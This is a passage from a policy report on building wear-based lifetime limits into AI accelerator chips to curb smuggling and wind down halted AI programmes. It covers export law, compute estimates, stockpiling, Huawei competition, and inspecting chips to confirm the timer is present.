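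The limit could also increase waste. Keeping 10,000 accelerators running for six years would take 20,000 chips with a three-year limit, even if the first 10,000 were still in good condition. Memory packaged with an expired chip would probably go to waste too. For owners who replace everything after three years anyway, the extra waste comes from the chips they can no longer resell.

Chips installed together would also expire at about the same time. In a cluster of 16,384 accelerators with an average limit of 36 months and a standard deviation of 3 months, about 2,200 would stop in the busiest month, or one every 20 minutes. An operator could avoid most of the disruption by replacing the chips earlier, but would lose some of the hours they had paid for. A timer that showed its remaining life would help the operator decide when to replace each chip.

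A chip that stops unexpectedly could be dangerous outside a data centre. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* points out that hospital CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems use its GPUs. Manufacturers could leave the limit out of chips for those uses, as Gupta and Kahng proposed for pacemakers. They would then have to keep people from diverting the unlimited chips into AI clusters.

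Buyers may also suspect that a chip with one built-in limit has others. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors. Nvidia denied that they did. A published expiry date would be easier to defend than a hidden switch, but foreign customers might still prefer a competitor's chip that lasts longer.

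### Nvidia and the Chip Security Act

In August 2025, Nvidia responded to proposals for controls that could disable GPUs remotely without the user's knowledge or consent. The company wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It warned that such features would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", as quoted in GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025).

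Part of that objection does not apply to a wear-based limit. A hacker could not remotely trigger a timer that has no connection to the outside, and the manufacturer could tell buyers about the limit before they paid. Nvidia's concern about equipment that people depend on still applies, as it does to any mechanism that stops a working chip.

Congress has also moved away from kill switches. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips. According to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, that version could have allowed remote kill switches. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a replacement text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

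A June 2026 version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is much more explicit. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of verifying whether exported AI chips had been illegally diverted. Sellers could use on-site audits, statements from a trusted company that it can account for every chip, or location checks. In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is less than 150 kilometres from the server.

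Under one clause, the Act does not direct the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. A built-in lifetime limit would hinder functionality by design, so the Act would not call for one, although the clause does not ban such mechanisms. A wear-based timer also would not meet the Act's main requirement, because it does not show where a chip is.

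The Act could lead to stronger measures later. The department would have to study improvements within two years, including ways to prevent unauthorised use. It could require suitable ones up to two years after completing its assessment. It would also have to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, which is close to the bargain Petrie described. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States.

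By early December 2026, the Act was close to passing. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had approved adding it to the annual defence bill. Her unnamed sources said it had changed very little in negotiations, but Congress had not released the final text, so some details may differ from the June version.

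Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. In the same week as the Senate approval, however, Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where GPUs are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts its coverage at more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Although Nvidia now accepts more tracking, there is no sign that it has changed its position on mechanisms that stop chips from working.

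### How long it would take

No published estimate covers how long a wear-based limit for accelerators would take to develop and deploy. The closest is CNAS's estimate for secure on-chip mechanisms, which Ansari cites. CNAS estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years later. On that schedule, if work started at the beginning of 2027, the mechanism would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

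A three-year limit would take effect even later. The earliest chips could go on sale between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and those that ran continuously would expire three years after that. Licences on the same chips could take effect on the day of sale.

Testing a wear-based timer might add more time. Engineers can test an antifuse counter by quickly running through its whole count, but a wear-based timer takes three years to reach its limit under normal conditions. The manufacturer would have to wait that long or rely on accelerated tests, which have the extrapolation errors described earlier. A timer designed for one manufacturing process might also need new tests for the next.

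Rapid growth in AI hardware would help any new mechanism spread. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, and every new chip had the mechanism, older chips would provide about 4% of the total after four years. They would still work, though, and 4% of a much larger total could be a lot of computing power.

Ansari warns that development and deployment would take about as long as a few companies will continue to dominate advanced chipmaking. Once more countries can make such chips, a limit that only some manufacturers build in becomes easier to avoid. Firmware licensing could start much sooner on suitable chips, which is a further reason to develop it first.

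## When would a working lifetime limit still fail to make AI safer?

If the timer works, owners cannot bypass it, and manufacturers build it into new accelerators, the limit could serve three safety purposes: shrinking the stock of smuggled chips, making owners return regularly to a supplier who can refuse them, and gradually reducing the computing capacity of a country or company that has agreed to halt its AI programme. How well it serves any of these purposes depends first on how much computation a chip can do before it expires.

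### How much computing fits into three years

A group of chips can perform this many operations before they expire:

total operations = N × s × u × t

Here *N* is the number of chips, *s* is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, *u* is the average share of that speed the chips reach, and *t* is the limit in seconds. If 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second (about that of an H100) run continuously for three years at 40% utilisation, they perform about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

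One smuggler could plausibly obtain that many chips. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes one order in the indictment for 27 H100 servers, priced at about $7.6 million. If each server held eight GPUs, $300 million would have bought about 8,500 GPUs at that price.

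A model doesn't have to be the largest in the world to be dangerous, and the 10,000 chips could do about three-quarters of the computation in the largest known training run before they expired. In 2026, the research institute Epoch AI still listed that run as xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Newer models have probably used more, since training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

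The table shows how long different stocks of chips would take to reach three totals of computation, again at 40% utilisation. The largest stock, 660,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100), is the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) of what smugglers brought into China through 2025. The lowest total is the training compute of BLOOM, a language model from 2022, and the middle one is the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Both figures come from Ansari.

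| Total operations | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 660,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10²³ (BLOOM) | 40 hours | 4 hours | 37 minutes |
| 10²⁵ (EU threshold) | 29 days | 2.9 days | 11 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 4 years | 4.8 months | 22 days |

The last column measures total capacity. It would be hard to use all the smuggled chips for one training run, because they belong to many owners in different places. But the table shows that limiting each chip's hours does little to constrain a project with many chips. A developer with 120,000 chips could do in three months what would take 10,000 chips three years, using only a twelfth of each chip's allowance. Epoch AI suggests that developers may also use more chips if training runs stop getting longer.

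Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further for a particular purpose, typically needs less than 1% of the original training compute. For a model the size of Grok 4, that is at most 15 days on 10,000 chips.

Running a finished model can take even less. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter (one of its adjustable numbers) for each token, or word fragment, it processes. At 10% utilisation, one server with eight H100s could process about 350 million tokens a day with a 100-billion-parameter model. A three-year limit on the server would do little to stop someone from using that model to help with a cyberattack.

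A trained model also outlasts the chips that produced it. Its owner can copy it to other hardware before the chips expire, and once someone has published a model, nobody can recall it.

### Shrinking a smuggled stock

If smugglers bring in the same number of chips every year, the number in use depends on how long each one lasts. A three-year limit would halve that number if the chips would otherwise run for six years, the upper end of the typical lifespan given by Epoch AI. If smuggling stopped, every chip that ran continuously would stop working within three years.

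The limit does much less while the stock is growing. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the AI computing capacity that manufacturers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If smuggling grows at the same rate and every chip runs continuously, the share of the stock's computing power that comes from chips older than *L* years is:

share = 2^(−L / 0.75)

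A three-year limit would remove only about 6% of the stock, a two-year limit 16%, and a one-year limit 40%. Halving the stock would require a nine-month limit, and an honest buyer would then need four chips in succession to cover three years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals because the last two years of shipments would dominate the total even if no chip ever wore out.

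A three-year limit may also come too late to keep smuggled chips out of frontier training. Epoch AI measured how long after a chip design's release developers were still publishing models trained on it that ranked among the ten largest at the time. For five designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. At the median, a chip bought two years after its design's release would have less than two years of frontier training left. The limit would mainly remove the later years, when owners use the chip to train smaller models or run finished ones.

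### Making owners return to the supplier

When a chip expires, its owner has to buy another, which gives the supplier a chance to refuse. This could help in cases like that of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and that Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. The government's statement announced no charges. Refusing further sales does not affect chips a company already has, but with a three-year limit, a chip bought just before the refusal and run continuously would stop in mid-2028.

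The supplier also has to know who the customer is. In the California case, prosecutors say the defendant gave manufacturers false documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore. A smuggler with a convincing front company could use that company again when the chips expired.

However, each new order gives investigators another chance to notice the smuggling. If every order carried an independent 10% chance of discovery, a smuggler who replaced his chips every three years would place two orders in six years and have a 19% chance of being caught. With a six-month limit, he would place twelve orders and the chance would rise to 72%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because a route that has worked once is more likely to work again.

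Short limits also burden honest owners. O'Gara and colleagues point out that licences granting less computing must be renewed more often. With a wear-based limit, each renewal means buying, shipping and installing hardware, so a limit of a few months would be impractical for most customers.

### Running down a halted programme

If governments agreed to halt some kinds of AI development, they could stop the production and sale of accelerators and let the existing ones expire. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* considers a different tool for such a halt, a cap on the operations in a training run, and notes that developers could evade it by splitting the work into smaller tasks. Splitting the work would not evade a lifetime limit, because each chip's operating hours still add up.

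But the chips would keep running for some time after the halt began. In a fleet with a three-year limit and an even spread of ages, the average chip would have a year and a half left. If purchases had doubled every nine months, most chips would be fairly new, and the average chip would have about 2.1 years left. A programme with 100,000 such chips could still perform about 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for five training runs the size of Grok 4.

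A limit on powered use has a worse problem, because only a government that cheated would use up its allowance. A government that honoured the agreement would switch its chips off, preserving their remaining hours, and could switch them back on if the agreement collapsed ten years later. Inspectors could prevent this by destroying the stored chips, but with that much access they wouldn't need a timer. A limit meant to end a halted programme's capacity would therefore have to run on calendar time, which favours the unpowered timers described earlier.

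The three purposes call for quite different limits:

| Purpose | How short | How sharp | How widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink a smuggled stock | Nine months to halve a stock growing at the recent rate; three years if the inflow is constant and chips would otherwise last six | A spread of 10–20% is acceptable, since early and late expiries average out | Every controlled chip sold where smugglers can buy |
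| Make owners return | About six months, if a refusal is to take effect within three months on average | Within a month or two, so that honest owners can plan replacements | Every chip the owner could buy instead |
| Run down a halted programme | A calendar limit shorter than the agreement is likely to last | Far fewer than 1% late, since 1% of a million chips is 10,000 | Nearly every accelerator in the world, including those already sold |

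### Stored chips

Stockpiling also weakens the limit in ordinary times. A smuggler could run a third of his chips at a time, which would stretch a three-year allowance over nine years. Epoch AI notes that chips sit in warehouses when the electricity grid cannot power them, so some owners would stockpile without meaning to.

A stored chip does no computing, however, and loses value. Epoch AI estimates that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a chip that came out of storage after five years would need more than five times as much electricity as a new one for the same work. Owners would therefore have little reason to store chips unless they expected to be cut off from buying new ones, which would be a strong reason.

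### Chips without the mechanism

Accelerators already sold have no lifetime limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts their combined capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A tenth of that capacity would need about ten days to perform as many operations as Grok 4's training used. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the number of chips without governance mechanisms keeps growing while researchers develop those mechanisms, and they particularly value approaches that would work on existing chips. A timer inside the silicon cannot be added to existing chips, though a licence check in firmware could be.

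Old chips make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. This helps keep smugglers from catching up with the leading companies, but it helps less if a fixed amount of computing is enough to do harm.

Other suppliers could also sell chips without a limit. Nvidia accounts for just over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, so a rule that covered only Nvidia would miss about a third. A US law could also cover much of the rest, which Google and Amazon designed for their own data centres, but it could not cover Huawei's Ascend chips.

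Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s based on their specifications. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year, but more than the median estimate of all the AI computing power smuggled into China through 2025. One data centre in Inner Mongolia already has about 81,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). At 40% utilisation, it could match Grok 4's training compute in about six months. Its real performance is probably lower, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

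An expiry date on US chips would give buyers another reason to prefer Huawei. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has already told domestic technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. For now, extra demand would not lead Huawei to produce many more of its Ascend chips, because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. A lifetime limit on US chips would therefore have more effect in the next few years than later, but manufacturers could not deploy it widely until the 2030s.

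### Better algorithms and faster chips

Developers can do more each year with a fixed number of accelerator hours. Ansari describes how they get more from the same amount of computing by improving training methods, using distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), and letting a model work longer on each problem. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the level. Some of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition, so algorithms have improved less than these figures suggest.

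Suppose the computing needed for a given task halves every year. A chip then does twice as much in its second year as in its first, and four times as much in its third, so its three-year total is seven times the first year's work. An owner who stored the chip for three years before using it would get eight times as much from every hour of use as in that first year.

Chips also get faster. Epoch AI finds that the performance of a single chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, so a chip designed three years from now would do about four times as much work per hour as one designed today. Its maker would have to cut a three-year limit to about nine months to allow the same number of operations. A regulator could shorten the limit for future chips, but could not change it on chips already sold. A limit that counted operations would adjust automatically to faster hardware, though not to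 better algorithms.

### Emergencies

Petrie thinks an off-switch would be most valuable if the risks changed quickly, for example if a leading laboratory discovered that a common way of developing AI led to systems that seek power and can make biological weapons. Regulators might then want certain work to stop within days. In that time, a wear-based limit would stop only the few oldest chips, regardless of what they were being used for.

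*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* argues that safe use of frontier models needs dynamic control, with chips that normally run at full speed and slow down only when necessary. A lifetime limit cannot provide this. As a backstop to licences, it could stop chips that escaped the emergency measures, but only years later.

### Errors before the chip stops

If the silent errors of an ageing chip affected a safety test or a system that monitors other AI models, people might trust a model they shouldn't. A lifetime limit could reduce this risk by retiring chips before they become unreliable. But it could also increase the risk if manufacturers used smaller guardbands, as Gupta and Kahng suggest, because the main circuits would then have little margin left when the timer was due to fire.

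Chips whose timers fired late would be the most exposed. In the earlier example of 36 wires with an average limit of 36 months, 1% of chips ran for more than 43 months. A manufacturer could avoid most of the problem by setting the guardband for 43 months. If transistor ageing grows with the sixth root of time, that guardband would have to cover only about 3% more ageing than one set for 36 months. It would have to cover more if faster-growing damage, such as hot-carrier damage, dominated.

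A chip with little margin may also be easier to attack. An engineer at Siemens told Semiconductor Engineering that the closer a device is to failing, the more vulnerable it becomes to side-channel attacks, which exploit physical effects such as power use or timing. An Infineon executive said that ageing in unprotected chips can resemble the effects of an attack that deliberately causes errors. On an accelerator with both a wear limit and a licence check, an error at the right moment might let an attacker past the check. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by keeping a full guardband for the security circuits, even if it trimmed the guardband elsewhere.

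### Users who pose little danger

A limit built into every accelerator would mostly affect people who are not developing frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

A lifetime limit would hurt users with small budgets most, since they depend on keeping hardware for a long time or buying it second-hand. Goedecke mentions an online commenter who said their academic GPU cluster had lasted six years with less than 20% of the GPUs failing. A three-year limit on powered use would have stopped a busy cluster like that halfway through those six years. Researchers outside the large companies who test AI systems for dangers could lose access to chips in the same way, while the companies would replace theirs.

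Exempting universities would create the same risk of diversion as exempting medical equipment. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users by three routes, one of which is direct acquisition by universities and research institutions. An exemption would need some other check on where the chips went, such as inspections or proof of location.

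### Checking that the timer is there

A government relying on the limit would need evidence that chips contained it. Petrie proposes auditing a chip's final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of chips lacked the timer, inspectors would have to examine about 300 chips and find it in all of them. At the H100's release price of $34,000, these inspections would destroy about $10 million of hardware. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% would require examining about 3,000 chips, worth about $100 million.

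Inspectors could find the timer without knowing whether it would expire on time. A wire could be in the right place and still last far too long because of its grain structure or the metal around it. To check, inspectors would also have to run some of the chips to failure. Like the manufacturer, they would have to choose between waiting a long time and using accelerated tests.

Buyers who suspected a second, hidden limit would have to account for every circuit on the chip, which is harder than comparing a known timer with a drawing, as inspectors can. Letting buyers' experts audit the design and the factory would help, but manufacturers would have to reveal valuable secrets.

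In an international halt, each side would need to check the other's chips, including those the other side made in its own factories. Random sampling works only if inspectors can choose from all the chips. A government that secretly made a batch without timers could offer the rest for inspection and pass every test.
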